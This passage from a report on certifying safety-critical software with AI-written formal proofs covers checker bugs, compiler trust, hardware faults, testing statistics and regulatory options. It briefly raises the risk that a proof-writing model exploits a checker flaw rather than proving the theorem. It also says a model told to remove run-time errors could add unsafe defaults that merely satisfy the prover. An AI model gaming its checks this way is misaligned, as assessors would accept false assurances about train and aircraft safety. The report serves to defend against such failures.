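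These were deliberate demonstrations, and none of them is evidence that anyone's honest proof was false. An engineer writing an ordinary proof would be very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. The risk is somewhat higher with AI, because developers train and run models to get proofs accepted, and a model might find it easier to exploit a flaw in the checker than to prove the theorem. Models also helped discover some of these bugs, so people who want to fix them can use the same ability.

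Errors in specifications are still the larger concern for certification. Researchers have found them in a substantial share of AI-written contracts, whereas each of the checker exploits took deliberate effort. But a checker bug could affect every proof in a project at once, so some protection against such bugs is warranted.

### Listing axioms, adding checkers and isolating the proof

The easiest safeguard is to check which axioms a theorem depends on. Lean's `#print axioms` and Rocq's `Print Assumptions` trace the proof through every lemma it uses and list those axioms, including any steps left unproved. On SP1, this would have exposed the six load instructions with missing proofs. It would have missed the other five problem instructions, because these commands don't list conditions written into a theorem's statement and can't be run on a theorem that doesn't exist.

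Lean's comparator tool also protects the theorem statement. It takes a file that people have approved, which contains the theorem and its definitions but no proof, and a second file from the untrusted author, which contains the proof. It processes the author's file in isolation, confirms that the theorem and everything it refers to are unchanged, allows only approved axioms, and passes the proof to the kernel. This keeps a program hidden in the proof file from interfering with the check, which is the separation DO-330 calls for between an unqualified tool and the tool that checks it.

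If the SP1 team had put all 62 intended theorems in the approved file, comparator would have reported the three missing ones as well as the six unfinished ones. It could not have detected a contradictory assumption or a wrong load size in that file, so people have to find those errors with the methods for testing specifications.

A second checker protects against bugs in the first. Lean (2026) hosts a public site where developers can submit their own kernels, including versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself. Comparing their results reveals bugs that running one kernel alone would miss. The protection depends on how different the checkers are. For example, lean4lean shared the serious kernel bug because its code for data types was adapted from the official kernel.

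Pothon argues that using two sufficiently different proof tools could also reduce the qualification work. At levels A and B, a single tool used to justify dropping tests needs TQL-4, but he suggests that each of the two might need only TQL-5. That would help with Lean or Rocq, because at TQL-5 the supplier needs no records of the checker's development. But authorities may not agree, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software discussed the idea without reaching a consensus, and Pothon therefore published it as his own view.

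He also says that dissimilar tools should not share libraries, and that even using the same programming language may be a problem. There is a reasonable case that a C++ kernel and an independent Rust kernel are dissimilar. The case would be weaker for two kernels written by the same AI model, because the model could misunderstand a logical rule the same way in both. FAS adds that for a tool at TQL-4 or above, the tools used to build it also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. People would therefore have to review and test an AI-written checker, which is small enough for this to be realistic.

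### Freezing the checker while the model changes

DO-330 allows a project to reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the tool's version, its operating environment and what the project needs from it all stay the same. Pothon explains that if the tool changes, the project must analyse the change and decide what to verify again. At every qualification level, the project must also analyse the tool's known problems.

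These two duties can conflict. A supplier that adopted Lean 4.32.1 on 22 July 2026 had a checker with a known soundness bug by 28 July. It could upgrade and repeat some of the qualification, or keep the old version and show that the bug does not affect its proofs. Showing this may be quite easy, because the bug required an unusual kind of data type and a program can search the proofs for that type.

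A supplier could also keep the qualified version for credit and rerun every proof in the newest release as a precaution. FAS says a tool needs no qualification if the project doesn't use it to satisfy an objective, so the extra run would add little paperwork. If the new release rejected a proof, engineers would have to find out why. The reason may be harmless, since an update can rename or remove a lemma that the proof uses. Klaus and colleagues found that their tools drifted apart because they depended on different versions of Lean. The supplier should therefore archive the libraries and the translator with the proofs. It should also export the proofs in the low-level form that independent checkers read.

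The provider can update the model at any time, and a supplier can switch to a better one halfway through a project, because the validity of an accepted proof doesn't depend on the model that wrote it. This applies only to proof writing. If a supplier relied on a model's translation without verifying it, every new version of the model would be a new tool to qualify.

The version of the proved software matters more than the version of the model. The SP1 proofs came with the version numbers of Lean and its mathematical library, but Gunton found no record of which version of SP1 the team translated. He recommends recording it, along with the version of the processor specification, and repeating the translation and the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. Without that record, an assessor could successfully rerun every proof and still not know whether the proofs apply to the software in the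 vehicle.

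## Deciding which tests must stay

Most proofs are about source code, even when the specification is right, the checker is sound and the version numbers match. A test on the finished train also exercises the machine code, the processor, the other software and the sensors. Before a supplier drops any tests, someone has to work out which of them were the only check on something the proof assumes.

Each fault below could let the train run too fast even though the brake function has the correct line, `brake = (speed > limit);`, and its proof is still valid.

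| Where the fault is | What happens |
|---|---|
| Compiler | The machine code compares only part of each number |
| Run-time library | A faulty memory routine overwrites `limit` with a higher value |
| Operating system | Another task keeps the processor busy, so the function never runs |
| Timing | The function gives the right answer after the deadline |
| Processor or memory | A stray particle flips one bit of `limit` |
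| Sensor | The wheels slide, and the sensor reports 150 km/h when the train is doing 170 |

### From source code to machine code

DO-333 requires developers who prove properties of source code instead of testing the executable to show that compilation preserves those properties. They can do this by comparing the source with the compiled code, using a verified compiler, or proving the properties directly on the compiled code.

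A plain compilation of the brake line produces something like this:

```
load     r1, speed
load     r2, limit
compare  r1, r2
set      r3 to 1 if r1 > r2, otherwise to 0
store    r3, brake
```

An engineer can trace each instruction to the source and confirm that nothing is missing or extra. If the compiler chose a `load` that fetches only the lowest eight bits, a speed of 1800 would become 8 and a limit of 1600 would become 64, so a train doing 180 km/h under a limit of 160 would not brake. To catch this, the engineer has to notice that it is the wrong kind of `load`. A test on the real computer would find the fault easily, because a speed of 1500 becomes 220, and the brake would come on at 150 km/h even though the train is under the limit.

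Moy and Ledinot list what makes this tracing practical: coding rules that ban constructs hard to follow into the object code, compiler options that preserve the program's control flow, and analyses supplied by the compiler's vendor. Airbus analyses its compiled code, including the effects of the compiler options, to support its unit proofs. Developers usually accept somewhat slower code, because heavily optimised code no longer resembles its source. The people and tools that make the comparison become part of the trusted base, along with the processor.

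A verified compiler removes most of that work. Optimising compilers constantly rewrite programs, and every rewriting depends on a small mathematical claim. Division is slow, for example, so a compiler might replace it with a multiplication and a shift of the binary digits, which has the effect of dividing by 65,536:

```
x / 10    becomes    (x * 6554) / 65536
```

If the product doesn't overflow, the two versions agree for every whole number from 0 to 16,388. For 16,389, the new version gives 1639 instead of 1638. Speeds and limits in the brake function never get that high, so no test of that function would expose the mistake, but a distance in metres could be large enough to expose it. A proof of the compiler has to cover every number the rule applies to, so nobody could prove this rule correct without restricting which numbers it applies to.

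CompCert, the compiler qualified for the ATR aircraft, has such proofs for its optimisations. Its guarantee holds only if the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined, such as writing outside an array, so the developer must first rule out run-time errors. The developer must also trust the formal definitions of C and the assembly language, the proof assistant, the software that reads the source and prints the result, and the assembler and linker that produce the executable. Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that compilers were rarely qualified because of the effort involved, and the ATR project is still an exception.

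The proofs about xv6 and the 123 libraries use the remaining option, which is to verify compiled code, so they don't depend on a compiler. Keles adds that one model of the processor then works for programs in every language and is presumably simpler than a definition of C or Rust. But he still considers the trusted base "huge", because it includes the models of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. The supplier also has to redo or repair the proof whenever the machine code changes, even if only because of a new compiler version. Cheap AI-written proofs help most with this repeated work, which used to make the approach unattractive for software with frequent releases.

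For small control functions, comparing source and object code is probably enough, and assessors already know how to judge it. None of the three methods covers the rest of the table.

### Where bugs in verified software turned up

Researchers who have looked for bugs in verified software have mostly found them just outside the proved part.

Ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attack on lean-zip. The researcher removed the proofs and documentation so that the attacker, a Claude agent, would not know the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers made almost 106 million attempts in about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the compiled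 application code but found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in Lean's run-time library, the C++ code used by compiled Lean programs for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the library reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. The largest number it can hold is 2⁶⁴ − 1. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file lists this number as the size of its contents, so the sum wraps around to 23. The program then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more into them. Every version of Lean up to that time had the bug, and no proof about lean-zip could have revealed it, because all of them assumed that the library works.

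The other bug was in the code for reading ZIP file headers, and that code had no proofs. It used the size given in the header without comparing it with the actual file, and ran out of memory.

Compilers show the same pattern. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random programs. If two compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave differently, at least one of the compilers is wrong. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the team found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

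In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate several computers. Code review and testing found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and in the "shim", the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the operating system, according to a passage from the study that Faria (2017) quotes in a mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Fonseca's team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the proved protocols and found none. MIT's lecture notes, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, list some of the unverified parts such systems depend on, including the operating system that sends their messages and the verifier itself.

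All of this was research software. Finding no bugs in the verified parts doesn't prove there were none, and 16 bugs don't mean much without a count for similar unverified systems. But the three studies agree closely on where testers should look. A supplier that drops unit tests for proved functions would do well to use part of the saving to test the code that joins those functions to drivers, libraries and the operating system.

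The contracts can help with this. Moy and Ledinot point out that a contract can be both a formula for a prover and a check that runs inside the program. If engineers switch these checks on during integration tests, any call that breaks a precondition stops the program. A sensor value of 7000 would trigger the check the first time it reached the brake function. The test would then expose a false assumption behind the proof, which is more useful than confirming again that the function compares two numbers correctly.

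### Timing

The brake contract sets no deadline, and adding one would not be enough, because the time a function takes depends on the processor. Suppose the loop that searches for the lowest speed limit takes 10 processor cycles to read a value that is in the cache (a small, fast memory) and 100 to read one that is not. Reading 50 limits then takes between 500 and 5,000 cycles. Engineers who measure the loop a thousand times may never see the slowest case, because it requires every read to miss the cache.

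Analysis tools can calculate upper limits on execution time and stack memory from the machine code and a model of the processor. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus uses them for both purposes but does not treat them as a replacement for tests. Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, concedes that the calculation doesn't work on some processors, and argues that developers should then choose a more predictable processor instead of falling back on statistics. Kästner works for AbsInt, which sells such tools. His advice is sound for a new design, but a supplier that already has the hardware may not be able to follow it. In either case, the model of the processor may be wrong, and measurements on the real computer are the natural way to check it.

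### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air for four or five seconds. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that it lost about 100 feet and that 22 people had minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Kammel and Philip (2025) report that the fix affected about 6,000 jets. Operators had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight.

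High-energy particles can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, says that no solar particle storm was in progress that day and that a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause. The investigation may still change this account. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

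A flipped bit is a hardware fault, but the remedy was to go back to the previous version of the software. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners rely mainly on redundant computers to outvote or reject a corrupted result, and that software can add further protection. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that the new release added a function that no other channel cross-checked and that had too little protection of its own, though he stresses that this is a guess.

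On the A380's landing gear, Daniels's team kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit reversed. Applied to the brake function, the scheme works like this:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3, after reversing its bits back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the particle | 1600 | 1600 | 1600 |
| After the particle | 5696 | 1600 | 1600 |

The software takes the value that two copies share, 1600, and repairs the copy that differs. A prover could show that this works whenever only one copy is wrong. But an ordinary proof about source code assumes that memory keeps whatever the program stored there, and the particle makes that assumption false.

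The same assumption can even cause the compiler to remove the protection. Nothing in the source code makes the copies differ, so an optimising compiler may delete the vote as redundant. The rules of C allow this, so a verified compiler could do it too. Programmers can prevent it by marking the copies as data that may change unexpectedly. Engineers should corrupt a copy on the real computer to test whether the protection survives in the executable.

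The new release had presumably passed all the tests that certification required, and those tests didn't reveal the weakness either, so the recall isn't an argument for tests over proofs. An ordinary test checks the output for a chosen input and, like the proof, relies on the assumption that the memory works. Fault injection, radiation tests or a review of which data lacked protection would have been more likely to reveal the weakness.

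### How many hours of testing would be enough

A test of the complete system includes every layer, so enough hours without a failure should in principle address all the doubts at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long that would take.

They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate. If the rate is r per hour, the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−rt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the test has to be long enough that a system failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

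```
e^(−rt) = 0.05,    so    t = 3.0 / r
```

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the test time t is about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years. Testing several systems at once shortens this, but Butler and Finelli observe that more than ten are rarely affordable.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Duration with ten systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 12.5 days |
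| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 34,000 years |

Service experience is of limited help because it accumulates slowly. A fleet of 6,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 167 years without a failure to reach 3 billion hours. After a new software release, it is also unclear whether the old hours still count.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first extrapolates from how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs. Using data from an earlier experiment, they found that the last bug that had to be removed from one program would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would almost never fail together. But Knight and Leveson ran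 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce, since programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

The calculation weakens a common objection to replacing tests with proofs. No feasible amount of testing could measure a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹, so a supplier that drops its unit tests does not lose that measurement. A proof doesn't measure the failure rate either, but it rules out certain failures if the trusted base is sound. How likely the base is to be sound remains a matter of judgement.

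### Two channels, one of them proved

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a way to combine a measured failure rate with a judgement about a proof. The method grew out of one author's work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The reactor has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one. Either can shut the reactor down.

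A train could have a similar arrangement, with two channels that can each apply the emergency brake without the other. Channel A is complex and has been tested extensively. Channel B only compares speed with the limit, and has a proof. A "demand" is an occasion when the train has to brake.

1. The train fails to brake only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, and so neither does the pair.
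3. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
4. So the probability of failure is at most the probability that B is imperfect and A fails.
5. B's design either contains a fault or it doesn't, whatever happens on a particular day. Its imperfection therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

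Multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong for two ordinary channels. Suppose each fails once in a thousand demands. A demand that makes A fail is probably a difficult one, so B is more likely to fail on it too, and the pair could fail together much more often than once in a million demands.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, for faults that affect both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement:

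```
P(failure on a demand)  ≤  C  +  P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)
```

Their example is the top row of this table. The other rows show what happens when the figures improve.

| C | A fails | B is imperfect | Upper limit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Cutting the chance that B is imperfect by a factor of a hundred only halves the result, because C then accounts for most of it. Better proofs soon stop helping unless engineers also reduce what the channels have in common. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻⁷ a plausible value for C in some systems but recommend 10⁻⁵, partly because assessors in Britain commonly reject claims much smaller than that.

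The bound holds only under conditions that an assessor would have to check:

- Either channel can make the system safe by itself, and they share almost nothing.
- "Perfect" means that B will never cause a dangerous failure, which is more than having a valid proof. If there is one chance in a hundred that the specification misses a hazard, the probability of imperfection can't be below 10⁻², however good the proof is.
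- The figure for A comes from tests that resemble real operation, with a reliable way to tell right results from wrong ones. Littlewood and Rushby think this is feasible down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand, which by the earlier formula takes 30,000 demands without a failure.
- The assessor's doubts about A and B are independent, apart from those included in C. If one AI model interpreted the requirements for both channels, C should be larger.
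- B has never failed a final test. If it does, Littlewood and Rushby say that the developer must replace the whole channel, because the claim of perfection has gone.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later studied a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", which is closer to what an assessor could believe about real equipment.

The result is also a probability per demand, while the rules set a rate per hour. If the train needs emergency braking once in 1,000 hours, 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand becomes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, twenty times the 10⁻⁹ set for exceeding a speed limit. The pair would meet that figure only if the train needed emergency braking at most once in 20,000 hours.

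An average like this can also mislead, because every train of the same type has the same channel B. A 1% chance of imperfection means a 99% chance that B protects every train when A fails and a 1% chance that it protects none. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 demands a year. Ignoring C, the expected rate is one failure every ten years, but if B turns out to be imperfect, the rate could be ten a year. An assessor should ask how quickly the operator would notice and what it could do then.

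Adding a channel can also cause harm, since a faulty B might brake when there is no need. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily mostly costs money, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight. For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby therefore discuss a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the main channel goes wrong, so that another system can take over. They warn against building the monitor from the main channel's requirements, citing an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005.

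That aircraft had plenty of fuel, but not in the tanks that fed those engines. Two computers could control the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in control. It computed the correct commands, but a fault kept it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel and could have warned the crew, but the warning computer ignored its signals unless both control computers had failed. As far as the account shows, each part met its own requirements, so proving each part correct would not have prevented the problem. Only a check on how the parts behave together, with this combination of faults, could have revealed it before the flight.

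### Which tests to keep

A supplier has a good case for dropping unit tests when it has a reviewed contract, a qualified checker and evidence of property preservation. Even so, keeping a sample of the tests would take little work. Suppose a project has 3,000 proved functions and a compiler error breaks 30 of them. If engineers run unit tests on 300 functions chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the 30 is about 4%. So a tenth of the tests would probably reveal the error, provided that the tests for a broken function fail. A sample is much less likely to find an error that affects only one function, so it can supplement the comparison of source and object code but not replace it.

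Whether a proof can replace a robustness test depends on where the abnormal value comes from. A proof can cover every out-of-range input that the specification mentions, but not data that a hardware fault corrupts, so fault injection has to stay. Integration tests are harder to judge. DO-333 would let a proof replace them, but they are the tests most likely to find the kinds of bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found, and many of the requirements these tests check exist only in English. A supplier can reasonably run fewer integration tests where the interfaces have contracts and the code on both sides is proved.

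The table shows which tests are needed on technical grounds, but some rules are stricter. For example, EN 50716 makes dynamic testing of components mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, whatever the supplier has proved.

| Type of test | What a sound proof can do | What still needs a test or a check |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Replace them | A random sample on the real computer, unless the proof is about the compiled code |
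| Robustness tests | Replace those for abnormal inputs that the specification covers | Data that a hardware fault has corrupted |
| Structural coverage | Replace it for proved functions | Missing requirements, unreachable code and all unproved code |
| Integration tests | Reduce them | Connections to unproved code, and requirements that nobody has formalised |
| Hardware tests | Leave them untouched | Timing, memory, the processor and protection against flipped bits |
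| Field trials | Leave them untouched | Sensors, surroundings, the people involved and the requirements themselves |

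## Choosing whether and how to change the rules

The rules on dropping tests differ between industries. An avionics assessor could already accept proofs in place of many unit tests, while the rail standard EN 50716 makes component tests mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Regulators and standards bodies have published a lot about AI since 2024, mostly about AI that runs in the aircraft, train or car. Very little of it covers AI that helps write software or proofs.

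### Official positions on AI in development

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also consulted on a concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and highly automated operations.

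EASA is working on development tools separately, according to slides by its representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. It said that if a project relies on unverified output in safety-related work, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk. This matches the reasoning for not qualifying a proof writer when a proof checker examines its work. The paper is the clearest statement on development tools, but it is a non-binding discussion paper about AI tools in general.

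The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is about AI in the product. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe it as covering aeronautical systems "implemented with machine learning", and were then aiming to publish it in June 2026. By that month the target had slipped to the end of the year, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is also mainly about AI in aviation products and operations, as is *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository.

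The general industrial standards come closer to addressing the question. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explicitly covers AI used to design and develop safety functions. Its example classification has one scale for how a project uses the AI and another for how well engineers can assure the technology. On the first scale, level B is for AI used only during development, and level D is for AI that cannot affect the safety function because it is kept separate. On the second, existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs extra methods, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III.

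An AI proof writer works only during development, which suggests level B. A large language model on its own looks like Class III, and the report offers no way to reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III at level B. If the proof checker counts as an extra method, the model moves to Class II and a supplier can proceed. One could also argue for level D, because the checker stands between the model and the product. An assessor could therefore find the same proof unacceptable or unproblematic, depending on how they read a table that was only meant as an example.

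A more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, may settle this. BSI says it covers AI used to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions, and that AI specialists are drafting it with the committee for functional safety, the field of IEC 61508. According to ELISA, the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The specification was still at an early stage in 2026, since comments on the committee draft of Part 3 closed only on 11 April (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*). IEC 61508 has also been under revision for several years, and its 2010 edition has no rules for AI-written proofs.

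In rail, CENELEC is limiting its amendment on AI to clarifications because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work are still immature. The draft amendment's examples of generative AI include writing code from a plain-language specification and test cases from requirements.

None of these documents forbids a supplier from submitting an AI-written proof, and none settles how much credit it would earn.

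### Five choices

Authorities and standards committees could respond in five ways, some of which they could combine.

| Choice | What it would take | Cost if it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the rules alone | Nothing; each supplier agrees its plan with its assessor | Suppliers keep running redundant tests, and similar proofs get different decisions |
| Issue guidance on AI-written proofs | A revised FAA advisory circular and EASA equivalent; an informative annex in rail; an ISO specification | Weak proofs that fit the guidance pass on many projects |
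| Let proofs replace more tests | A new edition of DO-333; changed tables in EN 50716 and ISO 26262 | A fault that unit tests would have caught reaches a whole fleet |
| Require proof of listed properties | New binding regulations, or a "mandatory" grade in the rail standard | Suppliers pay for proofs that prevent few accidents, and some leave the market |
| Judge evidence for properties instead of process | A new method that authorities recognise alongside the current standards | Persuasive but wrong arguments replace checks that worked |

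### Leaving the rules alone

Companies that sell tools and services under the current rules have an interest in this choice. Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software* argues that EN 50716 already allows suppliers to use generative AI to write requirements, review them and trace them to code, as long as they follow the rules on tools. It also says that the standard prohibits AI in the software architecture at every SIL. That overstates the restriction, because a supplier may use a "not recommended" technique if it records its reasons. AdaCore has not waited for new rules either, and in November 2026 it was advertising GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs (AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*).

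The current rules have worked for those who tried hard enough. Airbus replaced most of its unit tests under these rules, and CompCert was qualified. New rules would also take a long time to write. DO-178C came out 19 years after DO-178B, and AI systems improve within months, so detailed rules about them could be obsolete by the time they were published.

But permission to use AI-written proofs helps a supplier little if it can't predict whether the assessor will accept them. Pothon and Ochem warned that one auditor may want more justification than another for conventional proof tools, and an AI system gives auditors one more thing to disagree about. Because suppliers rarely publish their certification plans, the precedents that supporters might expect from early approvals would mostly help the companies that set them. Airbus, for example, can build on its own history with the authorities,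 which a new supplier lacks.

### Issuing guidance under the existing text

EASA's September paper and the appendix planned for ISO/IEC TS 22440 support the case for guidance, as does Moy's 2017 complaint that the industry had no consensus on how to apply DO-333.

Much of the guidance could be short. For example, EASA could say what "fully and independently verified" means for a proof. A checker fully verifies that a proof is valid, but it doesn't verify the specification, so if a model writes both, only the proof is checked. Under DO-178C, someone other than the author normally does the checking, but the glossary allows a tool to do it instead. A proof checker should therefore count as independent, and EASA could confirm this in one sentence.

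Guidance should also make clear that an ordinary prover doesn't face new AI requirements just because it draws logical conclusions. Waller includes deductive engines and symbolic reasoning among the techniques that EASA regards as AI. Read literally, that could cover the conventional provers that Airbus has used for years.

New guidance might go unused. DO-333 was already guidance, and NASA added worked examples, but for years hardly anyone used either. Proofs were also expensive then, though, at least for low-level code. If suppliers still don't submit proofs once they are cheap and the new guidance is available, the authorities will have lost little except the time spent writing a few pages.

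The greater danger is that people will treat the guidance as a checklist. Suppose it asks for a file that the checker accepts, a list of axioms and a record of versions. A supplier could provide all three for a theorem with contradictory assumptions, as the SP1 audit showed. The authorities could reduce this risk by publishing good submissions alongside bad ones that each contain a known flaw for assessors to find in training.

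The FAA can revise an advisory circular without changing the regulations, and applicants could still propose another method. For a single project, it can act sooner by recording an agreed position in an issue paper.

### Letting proofs replace more tests

In avionics, there are few tests left that proofs should be newly allowed to replace. DO-333 already lets proofs replace unit and integration tests. It still requires tests on the target computer, and it should continue to. The most useful change would be clear rules for proving part of a component and testing the rest.

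In rail, by contrast, a SIL 4 supplier who follows EN 50716 gets credit for a proof but still has to run the component tests. We assume, as before, that unit tests cost $45,000 per thousand lines, and that a proof costs $20,000, with $5,000 going to AI usage and the rest to about 17 days of work on contracts and review.

| Evidence for a thousand lines | Cost |
|---|---|
| Unit tests only | $45,000 |
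| Unit tests and a proof | $65,000 |
| A proof and a tenth of the unit tests | $24,500 |

Under the current rule, the proof adds 44% to the cost of unit verification, less whatever the supplier saves on static analysis. If the proof were accepted in place of the tests, it would cut the cost by nearly half. CENELEC could add an approved combination of formal proof and a sample of component tests, but it would also have to relax the "mandatory" grade for dynamic testing.

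The best precedent for replacing tests with proofs is line 14 of the Paris Metro, whose supplier skipped unit tests on the proved modules. NVIDIA argues for doing the same in cars.

These examples come from expert teams that designed their code to be proved. A changed table would apply to everyone, including a supplier that bought its proofs from an AI company and whose engineers have never written a contract. The checker would accept those proofs too. CENELEC could attach conditions to the credit, such as independent review of the contracts and tests of a random sample on the real computer. If the sample revealed a fault that the proof should have excluded, the supplier would have to run the remaining tests. That is a reasonable safeguard, but nobody has yet published data on how often it would be needed.

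### Requiring proof of listed properties

The absence of run-time errors is the best candidate for a requirement, because tools can check for it without a hand-written specification and all three industries already treat it as a goal. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that testing covers only a tiny fraction of what a real system can do and cannot make the system robust against today's attackers. They call for investment rather than a mandate, but their argument would support either.

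Such a rule might prevent failures like the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The rocket was lost about 40 seconds after lift-off because its guidance software converted a value related to horizontal speed to a 16-bit integer, and the value was too large to fit. The error shut down both the main unit and its backup, which ran the same software. A sound analysis given the new rocket's speeds would have reported a possible overflow.

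Yet the engineers had considered this conversion and left it unprotected, because they had written the software for Ariane 4, on which the value could never get that high. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's speeds would have succeeded. Requiring proof would therefore achieve little unless suppliers also had to justify every assumed range again when they reused code.

Suppliers could also meet the letter of the rule in harmful ways. The wheel-slip formula from the automotive section could avoid dividing by zero like this:

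```
if (car == 0) slip = 0;
else slip = 100 * (car - wheel) / car;
```

This version can never divide by zero, so a prover will accept it. But if a faulty sensor reports a speed of zero on a motorway, the software will calculate that the wheels aren't slipping, and the anti-lock brakes won't respond. The old version would at least have failed visibly. An AI system told to remove every possible run-time error could add hundreds of such defaults, and someone would have to decide whether each one is safe.

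Britain tried a broader mandate in 1991, when its Ministry of Defence issued an interim standard that required formal methods for safety-critical software. In 2004 the ministry moved to a standard that let suppliers choose their evidence and argue that it was sufficient. Proofs were much more expensive in the 1990s, so Britain's experience doesn't show that a narrower mandate would fail now.

The safety benefit is uncertain in aviation, where Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths attributed to coding errors. Security may be a better reason to change the rules. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, which the same proofs would rule out. Past accidents are a poor guide to future attacks, and connected cars are more exposed to attack than the train computers of the 1990s were.

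A true mandate would be slow to introduce. Developers can depart from DO-178C, so adding an objective to it wouldn't bind them. The FAA would have to change its regulations after public consultation. For cars, regulators would have to amend both the UN regulations and the US safety standards. It would be much easier to start with new code at the highest integrity levels and allow justified exceptions for code that the tools can't handle.

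### Judging evidence for properties

The last option is to stop prescribing how developers work and ask them to show that the software has certain properties. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 report from the US National Academies, recommended this. Developers would state exactly what they claim about the software and under what assumptions, and present evidence for the claim. The report described a good development process as necessary but not sufficient.

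NASA and FAA staff later worked with industry on a version for aviation called the Overarching Properties. There are three, which apply to the brake function as follows:

| Property | Question | Evidence for the brake function |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is the written behaviour what people actually need? | Hazard analysis, review of the contract, tests on a track |
| Correctness | Does the product do what is written, in all foreseeable conditions? | The proof, property preservation, tests on the real computer |
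| Innocuity | Could any part that nobody asked for do harm? | Data-flow analysis, a search for extraneous code |

A supplier would still have to provide evidence for all three, but could choose the kind. An AI-written proof would contribute mostly to correctness. The supplier could then spend the money saved there on checking intent, which is attractive because errors found in service tend to be in the requirements. Under DO-178C, by contrast, a level A developer has to satisfy the same objectives whatever the product's main risks are.

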